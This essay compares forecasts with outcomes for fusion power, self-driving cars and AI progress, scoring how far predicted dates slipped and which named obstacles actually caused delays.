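The joke fits ITER fairly well if "thirty" is replaced with "about 17". However, the first-plasma column overstates the latest delay. In the 2016 plan, first plasma was a brief test of a half-finished machine. The 2024 plan drops that test and starts with a more complete machine, so the fusion experiments that matter slipped only four years, while first plasma slipped nine.

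Most of the delay since 2006 has come from manufacturing and management. Each partner supplies components made by its own companies, so a late design or a changed dimension in one country affects factories in several others. An outside review in 2013 strongly criticised the project's management. Later, engineers found that the edges of some sections of the reactor vessel did not match closely enough to weld, and that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields. The French nuclear regulator withheld permission to continue assembling the vessel, and the pandemic slowed factories and shipping. The 2024 plan also changed the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten. This change is closer to a physics problem because the wall material affects the plasma.

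ITER could still run into unexpected physics problems, because it has not yet produced any plasma. At NIF, the physics problems appeared only after the builders had finished the laser and started firing it. ITER's operators might likewise discover such a problem only after everything else is working.

### The private companies

Private companies are trying to move faster with smaller machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. The company had raised $4 billion by July 2026, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026).

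The company met its first important deadline. In 2018 it allowed about three years to develop a powerful new kind of superconducting magnet, and a large prototype worked in 2021. Physicists who reviewed the early plans had worried most about the magnets, according to an article on the company's own website (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). By August 2026 the company had tested 13 production magnets of the main type and found them nearly identical.

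The company had aimed to finish SPARC in 2025, but at the end of August 2026 it still expected to start operating the machine "in coming months". The more important goal, a Q above 1, will come after a period of increasingly powerful tests.

Shankland's reasons for confidence include decades of tokamak experiments and computer models that match real data. NIF's scientists gave similar reasons in 2007. But SPARC has a larger margin, because its design should reach a Q above 10 and it needs only a Q of 1 to succeed. NIF fell short of its target by a factor of ten. A similar shortfall in Q would leave SPARC close to the threshold, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. The company can also try different ways of running the machine, such as using the strongest magnetic field with a gentler plasma, or a weaker field with a plasma at higher pressure.

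Helion, a company in Washington State, has missed a more ambitious date. In 2021 it said that by 2024 its seventh machine, Polaris, would produce more electricity than it used. Polaris only began operating at the end of 2024. Helion also has a contract to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, which would be about a decade earlier than the demonstration plants in Takeda's fitted curve. General Fusion, a Canadian company, planned to have a demonstration machine running in England by 2025 but did not build it.

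The companies' record is short and mixed. Commonwealth solved a hard engineering problem on time, but none of the three had a complete machine working as promised by the date it first gave.

### Which obstacles were on the lists

Most of the years lost in fusion went to obstacles that somebody had already named. This partly reflects how broad the names were. "Hydrodynamic instabilities", one of the two headings from 1997, covers almost any way a collapsing capsule can go wrong, so hardly any mixing problem at NIF could have counted as unforeseen. A stricter reader might say that the physicists had named only the general subject. The years in the table are also rough estimates, because several problems usually delayed a project at once.

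| Obstacle | On the list beforehand? | Years it cost |
|---|---|---|
| US funding below the 1976 plan | Yes, as a condition of the forecast | Unknown, as nobody has built the reactor |
| Weak push, mixing and uneven squeeze at NIF | Yes, but simulations made them look manageable | About 10 in total |
| Agreeing to pay for ITER and choosing a site | Funding was a known risk | About 8 |
| ITER's management problems and faulty parts, and the pandemic | Only in general terms, and the pandemic not at all | 12, from the 2010 plan to the 2024 plan |
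| SPARC's new magnets | Yes, as the main worry | None |

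## Self-driving forecasts and the obstacles they missed

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so we can compare forecasts about self-driving cars with what happened. Most of the famous forecasts from the 2010s were far too early. A prominent sceptic predicted much later dates, but one of those was also wrong by about eight years.

### Forecasts from the 2010s

In September 2012 California's governor rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving Prius and signed a law setting rules for such cars. Claims Journal's *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars* (2012) notes that a Google engineer, Chris Urmson, sat in the driver's seat. At the ceremony Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people could experience this, according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within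 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. He also predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012).

Urmson later ran the project. Fortune (2015) reported that when reporters asked him in October 2015 when people could buy such a car, he indicated it would take about four years. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, made even bolder forecasts. An article that Brooks quoted in 2019 lists several of them, and the table includes two.

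| Forecast | Made | What happened | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: ordinary people can experience it within five years | 2012 | A driverless service near Phoenix was running by February 2021 | Up to 1.7 |
| Urmson: on sale in about four years | 2015 | Google's project became Waymo, which runs taxis and doesn't sell cars | At least 2.8 |
| Musk: "complete autonomy" by 2017 | 2015 | Owners still have to supervise their Teslas | At least 5 |
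| Musk: a million Teslas that need no attention from the driver by 2020 | 2019 | Tesla had registered about 2,000 driverless taxis in Texas by December 2026 | At least 4 |
| Urmson: a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years | 2019 | Waymo had 1,500 by May 2025 | About 1 |

Brin's slip factor is similar to the averages for weapons and immature spacecraft. The next three are much larger and still growing. Urmson's four-year forecast was partly a goal, since he told reporters he wanted his 12-year-old son never to need a driving licence. Musk's predicted date kept moving back. In 2015 he expected success in two or three years, and from 2019 he usually expected it within about a year.

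Other executives also made forecasts that failed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, kept a list of 20 forecasts that industry leaders had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. Brooks chose the list to show how strong the hype was, so it isn't a fair sample. Fortune's 2015 article says most car executives then expected a commercial self-driving car to be at least a decade away, which was much more accurate.

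Urmson, who by then had left Google and founded the self-driving company Aurora, also made a good forecast in 2019. He expected small fleets within five years but thought the cars would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* He avoided the main ambiguity in the earlier forecasts by forecasting small fleets and wide use separately.

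### Scoring a sceptic

Brooks (2018) argued in *My Dated Predictions* that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. He published a list of predictions with dates and has scored them every January since. Most of the dates are "no earlier than" (NET) dates. The scores in the table are stricter than his own.

| Prediction from January 2018 | Date | What happened | Score |
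|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Waymo's service near Phoenix was running by February 2021 | Right, or wrong by a few months |
| More extensive services in 10 major cities | NET 2025 | Waymo served five at the end of 2025 | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026 | Probably right |
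| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | NET 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024 | About eight years too late |
| A major city reserves a large area for driverless cars | NET 2027, by 2031 | Hardly any city has considered it | Probably too early |

Brooks was right that the industry's dates were unrealistic. However, a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. It counts as right even if the event never happens, so a forecaster can get a nearly perfect score by choosing very late dates. Brooks's list is therefore better evidence that the optimists were wrong than that he knew when the cars would arrive.

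Brooks is also reluctant to count the 2032 prediction as a miss. He concedes that Waymo's service looks and feels like what he described, but objects that remote staff help the cars and that the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he relaxed his definition and counted services with remote staff towards the 50 cities. That was generous, because it made his 50-city prediction easier to disprove, but by the same rule the 2032 prediction failed.

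The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics of self-driving cars as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo's rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Optimists then overestimated progress again. eWeek wrote that Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate, but in November 2026 it was providing a little over half a million.

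### Why demonstrations looked so good

Self-driving cars were already impressive in 2007, when a Carnegie Mellon team, with Urmson as its technology director, won the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on mock city streets. By 2012 a self-driving car could take a governor to a ceremony. Such rides showed that the cars could handle ordinary traffic, but most of the remaining work involved situations that rarely come up on a short ride.

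Suppose a car drives well except in certain unusual situations, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Ten kinds of situation each come up once in 1,000 miles, and another 30 each come up once in 10,000 miles. Each further group contains three times as many kinds as the last, each a tenth as common. Engineers fix one group at a time, starting with the most common. These numbers are invented to illustrate the general pattern.

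| Group the engineers have just fixed | Kinds of situation in it | Miles between failures afterwards | Chance of a perfect 10-mile ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 70 | 87% |
| Once in 1,000 miles | 10 | 230 | 96% |
| Once in 10,000 miles | 30 | 780 | 99% |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 90 | 2,600 | 99.6% |
| Once in a million miles | 270 | 8,600 | 99.9% |

A ten-mile demonstration usually goes perfectly even before the engineers have fixed anything, so it can't show which row of the table the car is in. Each step from one row to the next makes the car about 3.3 times as reliable, but it takes three times as many fixes as the step before, and engineers must drive ten times as far to find each problem. People call this the long tail of rare situations.

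In November 2025, a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on the steep street outside Brooks's house in San Francisco. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past on the side where the pallet stuck out. Brooks stood in its way and it backed up, then tried twice more. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. The Waymo eventually turned round, probably after a remote worker told it to.

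A large fleet can find rare problems much faster than a small one. *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that Waymo's cars passed their first million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million. Finding problems that are ten times as rare therefore needn't take ten times as many years. Forecasts will be too early if they ignore rare problems and too late if they assume that the fleet will stay small.

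Rare cases should matter less for AI that writes software, because it can rewrite a program that fails its tests, but nobody can undo a fatal crash. Self-driving cars are therefore probably a better guide to how long AI will take to spread through hospitals and factories than to when it will become a superhuman coder.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Even if engineers had fixed every problem, they would have needed an enormous amount of driving to prove it. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about once per 100 million miles. For a car with the same rate, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is about e^(−n ÷ 100 million). To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, testers need a distance over which a car that only matched them would have just a 5% chance of a clean record:

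e^(−n ÷ 100 million) = 0.05

n ≈ 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles

By the rule of three, after n miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 470 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND did a similar calculation in 2016 and got 275 million miles. RAND's figure is lower because it used deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless Future objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million. The difference hardly matters, because Google's cars had driven only about three quarters of a million miles by the time of Urmson's talk *How a driverless car sees the road* (2015). Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020)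 cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement, though it criticises the statistics behind that figure.

The same method shows that the early safety record was weak evidence that the cars were safe. In 2012 Google said its cars had driven themselves for more than 300,000 miles without an accident. The RAND report gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, or about 0.23 per 300,000 miles. An average driver would have had roughly a 79% chance of driving that far without an injury, and a car three times as dangerous would have had a 50% chance. Google's cars also had a person ready to take over.

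### Obstacles that surfaced late

In 2012, Sergey Brin said Google would concentrate on better sensors and on coping with hardware failures (Woofclan, *Google's Sergey Brin*, 2012). Later delays to self-driving cars came largely from other obstacles, some of which people had already identified.

Google itself knew about rare situations. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) points readers to examples such as people running red lights and close encounters with birds. In 2017, Brooks wrote about edge cases and unexpected consequences. Neither could have listed every situation that would cause trouble, so "rare situations" was a broad category, like "hydrodynamic instabilities" in fusion.

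Few of the early forecasts mentioned remote staff. Companies found that they could start a service before the cars could handle everything, as long as remote staff could advise the cars. Cruise, owned by General Motors, admitted that its staff had been intervening a few percent of the time. Remote help raises costs, but it allowed the first services to start earlier. It also largely explains Brooks's eight-year error, because in 2018 he had assumed that a driverless taxi would have to manage alone.

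Remote help created a new obstacle once the fleets grew. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it had few cars. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the surge in requests caused long delays for some of them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. This problem appeared only after almost everything else was working.

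Emergency scenes and regulation became serious obstacles in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that the authorities were worried about robotaxis causing traffic jams, interfering with emergency responses and injuring bystanders. That autumn a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged the person for tens of feet. Brooks says Cruise was not entirely open about the incident. The crash and Cruise's handling of it led General Motors to suspend the service late that year and close it in December 2024, which removed the early leader from the market. Because Waymo survived, the crash affected the date of the first driverless service much less than it affected Cruise.

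The main effect of cost and mapping has been to slow expansion. In 2012 Google's cars already relied on information collected by manually driven cars, so the need to prepare each area was clear from the start. Brooks saw Waymos with human drivers all along the peninsula south of San Francisco for months before the company offered driverless rides there. His 2018 list also included the price of sensors, but not the people who now clean and charge the cars or the gig workers who get around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. It is too early to judge his January 2023 view that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability", as quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023).

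| Obstacle | Who had named it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rare situations | Google in 2015 and Brooks in 2017, in general terms | Delayed the first services and still limits them |
| Proving safety | RAND in 2016 | Left early claims without good evidence |
| Dependence on remote staff | Largely missing from the early forecasts | Brought services forward but raised costs |
| Emergency scenes and regulators' reaction | Regulators' caution was a known risk, but not the Cruise crash | Ended Cruise and later restricted Waymo |
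| Sensors, staff and mapping | Brooks named sensors, and Google knew about mapping | Slowed the spread to new cities |

### The freeway pause of November 2026

Waymo's safety record on city streets is now strong. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo (2026) estimates that it prevented 841 such crashes. Together, these figures imply that its cars were in about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. This is ample data because injuries are so much more common than deaths. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives a smaller advantage and treats Austin as an exception.

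Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. It paused them in May 2026 because cars were driving into construction zones, and brought them back from late July after making changes. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. The rides had been available in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

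Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The 82% figure doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways, because Waymo compares them with human crash rates on surface streets. Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, describes the problem as trouble with construction zones and emergency vehicles, which are both ordinary hazards. Roadworks were a well-known obstacle that Waymo underestimated, and it had already tried to fix this problem once.

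Being as safe as human drivers may not be enough for the public either. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars would need to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He also said that the software keeps changing, so miles driven in earlier years may not show how safe today's cars are.

### From demonstration to wide use

The long wait after the first demonstrations looks different depending on where it ends.

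| Stage | Date | Years since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cars complete a race on mock city streets | 2007 | – |
| A car drives the governor, with an engineer at the wheel | September 2012 | About 5 |
| A driverless taxi service runs near Phoenix | By February 2021 | About 8 |
| Waymo provides half a million rides a week | November 2026 | About 6 |
| Driverless cars are in wide use across the country | Not yet | Unknown |

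The first driverless service, which kvynlim describes in *Waymo Safety Methodology*, came about 13 years after the race. More than 19 years after the race, wide use is still far off. All the driverless miles in Waymo's safety record add up to less than 0.01% of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. If Urmson's 2019 forecast holds, driverless cars will be everywhere sometime between 2049 and 2069.

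## Obstacles that AI forecasters named, and what became of them

Forecasts for fusion and self-driving cars were mostly too optimistic, but AI forecasts have erred in both directions. The field's founders expected human-level machines decades too early, while most people who forecast AI progress between 2022 and 2025 underestimated it.

### The first sixty years

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 40 years later, a slip factor of 4. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, and that forecast is now more than 60 years old. Simon and Newell's programs could already prove simple theorems in logic, and the two men expected similar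 methods to work on harder problems. But the number of possible moves or proof steps grows so quickly as problems get harder that faster computers couldn't keep up.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years after they were made, and experts' dates were similar to amateurs'. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether newer surveys show the same pattern. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 45 years away. By 2023 it was 24 years away, which is within the 15-to-25-year range.

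To avoid guessing a date, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts he met around 2012 how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10%, with no sign of acceleration, and at that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The question was sensible, since people know their subfield's past better than the whole field's future, but the answers are useful only if the pace stays the same. The pace changed almost at once, as neural networks trained on large amounts of data overtook older methods in one subfield after another.

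### Experts and superforecasters since 2016

Grace's 2016 survey also asked 352 researchers about 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. In June 2023, Alexander scored the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found them impressively good. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date and some before the survey went out. For example, researchers expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker to arrive in 2027, although one had beaten a former winner in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between 4 and 10 years.

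Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a difficult but possible task and give roughly the same number whenever someone asks. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky.

He also found that the order in which the 2022 group expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. This is worse news for anyone who estimates how long each obstacle on a list will last. The group expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds before it reached any other milestone, but AI still hadn't done so.

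A 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants produced similar errors. Some participants were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on four questions, and experts had given 24.6%. All four questions depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so the four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

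People were overconfident as well as slow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked for 90% intervals on how AI would do in programming contests. The intervals were so narrow and far apart that at most half of them can contain the actual result.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public over several years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The table adds two results from a separate survey of 421 people, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

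| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 hours (LEAP superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
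| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, end of 2025 | 88% (survey) | 81% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey) | 0.6% |

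Todd's first two forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on the hardest programming questions by 2030.

The survey's respondents, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast more accurately. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, several months after the survey, and forecast a lower score for a date a year later.

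Todd attributes his mistakes to two assumptions. He expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to the older trend, and he expected test scores to rise in a straight line. Suppose a score doubles every four months, going from 2% to 16% in a year. Adding another 14 points gives a forecast of 30% a year later, but if the doubling continues, the score passes 60% in eight months and reaches 100% before the year ends.

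### The mathematics surprise

The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off in the recent record. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was in a form that a computer can check line by line, and the community that maintains the checking software certified it the next day.

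The researchers expected to wait about 29 years but waited less than two, a slip factor of about 0.06. No project in the records of weapons, spacecraft or chemical plants finished nearly that early.

Other groups had expected the achievement sooner than 2054 but still gave it little chance of happening so soon:

- In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025.
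- In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For 2030 they gave 20%, as reported in AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Spread evenly, that implies a chance of roughly 5% by the end of 2026.
- Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI claims, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

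People saw original insight as an obstacle. Todd thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions whose answers somebody already knows and having a new idea. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also doubted in 2025 whether language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but withdrew those doubts in August 2026 because of the mathematics results. In mathematics, at least, this obstacle had seemed one of the more fundamental ones, but it was gone about a year after both men took it seriously.

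### Slower than AI 2027, faster than almost everyone else

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was among the most aggressive forecasts anyone had made in detail. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that real progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. By August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the range at 70–90%. Dividing 1 by the pace converts it into a slip factor:

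1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1

1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4

So the scenario ran late by somewhat less than the average 1950s weapon system, even though it described the path its creators thought most likely and their median dates were later than the scenario's. In November they concluded that AI was already speeding up research by more than they had assumed in the scenario for that date.

The exact percentage isn't very reliable. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and in February the same data gave a pace of 58–66% when they averaged by category but 75–84% when they averaged over individual predictions. One category, public awareness of AI, was their biggest miss but has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

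Forecasts of how people and governments would react have gone rather badly. *AI 2027* predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this by August. The survey respondents expected three times as much public concern as there was. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, also predicted that freely available models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts this as the essay's one clear mistake so far, with three major predictions on track and four undecided.

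The heads of AI companies have been too optimistic, but by less than their reputation suggests. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months, a slip factor of 1 to 3. For example, in March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) concluded that this wasn't yet true even at Anthropic.

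Anthropic also expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave this a 6% chance. It estimated that if Anthropic was right, AI would be making the company's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. Redwood itself expected them to be about twice as fast by early 2027. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI was already making coding at the leading companies twice as fast. If that is about right, progress has been slower than Anthropic's forecast required but faster than Redwood expected.

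### Training data, electricity and reliability

Between 2022 and 2025 people named many reasons why AI progress would soon stall. Three of the most common have had quite different fates.

The first AI models to write fluently learned from text that people had put online, which is in limited supply. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that companies would probably use up the high-quality text before 2026, and they later revised this to between 2026 and 2032. Companies got round the limit before reaching it by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Todd lists this kind of training among four sources of progress that have all kept working. It is less certain to work in fields without checkable answers, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,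 Lifland still lengthens his forecast a little in case AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute there.

The electricity shortage that some forecasters expected seems to have been postponed. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a summary of that year's State of AI Report, describes AI's barriers as social and material, not technical, and power is an obvious candidate for a material one. But up to the end of 2025, computing capacity grew at about the pace *AI 2027* had assumed, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the largest single training runs might have fallen behind. Companies have found enough power so far, but they need more every year. LEAP's experts expected AI's share of American electricity to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030, and most of that supply has yet to be built. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the growth in computing to slow, in which case this obstacle would take effect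 later than the forecasters who first named it thought.

Unreliability on long tasks is the obstacle that remains, though it has shrunk. When Patel asked the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2025 what was holding back AI agents, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures reliability on long tasks with a "time horizon". An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need.

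In April and May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked forecasters when it would reach eight hours. The experts' median date was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, revised their estimates of the current doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. At those rates, the 1.4 doublings from 3.1 to eight hours would take about six months. The experts' date therefore implies that the trend will slow a great deal.

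Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate, and a cheap way of checking the work changes the arithmetic completely. Suppose a job has ten steps and the AI gets each right 80% of the time:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Now suppose a test catches every failed step and the AI can try each one up to three times. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and the whole job with probability:

0.992¹⁰ ≈ 92%

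Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains some startling results in programming roughly by saying that the AI has not become any better at the individual steps. As of March 2026, it estimated that AI could complete, half the time, software jobs that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the result was easy to check and needed few new ideas. The jobs AI could complete nine times in ten were much shorter.

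In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood moved its AGI forecast later because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. A few months later, it almost doubled its probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

### Seeing, handling and changing the economy

Some obstacles remain. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96–98% of them correctly on a single try. But their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if they got it and its close variants right on every attempt. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

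Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it shows where the weak points are but exaggerates how often they matter. The 73% also depends on how many visual questions they included. More worryingly, letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. Longer reasoning has driven much of the recent progress, so vision may need a different solution.

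Progress on physical work has been slower still. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. None could by June 2023, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it by 2027. Construction zones still trouble driverless cars, as Waymo's freeway pause showed. Robots also can't practise a task a million times overnight, as a program can.

The people who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament were much too optimistic about technologies that require physical construction. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. If transformative AI needs large numbers of robots, factories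 and power stations, these errors are a reason to keep the long durations for those items on the list, even after shortening the ones for software.

AI's effects on the wider economy are also still small. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while American employers let go well over a million people in an ordinary month. Companies may not always admit, or know, that AI was the reason, but the true figure would have to be many times larger to noticeably change that total.

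It would be a mistake to count this as another forecast that failed. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on jobs or output by now. A rough calculation shows why. If people use AI for 5.7% of their work and it makes that work 30% more productive, total output rises by:

0.057 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7%

A gain of that size, spread over a few years, is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but it could become obvious fairly quickly if the share of work grows. Revenue has been growing faster than nearly everyone forecast. Even the survey respondents, who were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, expected the leading companies' combined revenue rate to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion.

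### Tasks that are hard to measure

AI has beaten the forecasts mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Much of the disagreement about dates is over what this implies for other tasks. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Erdil, who has argued for much later dates. Erdil puts less trust than Lifland in test scores as a guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs, though he doesn't necessarily expect slower progress on the tests. In the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. In the tournament, short-term accuracy likewise had almost no link to views about long-term risk. Accuracy about next year's scores has therefore been little help in judging which side is right about transformative AI.

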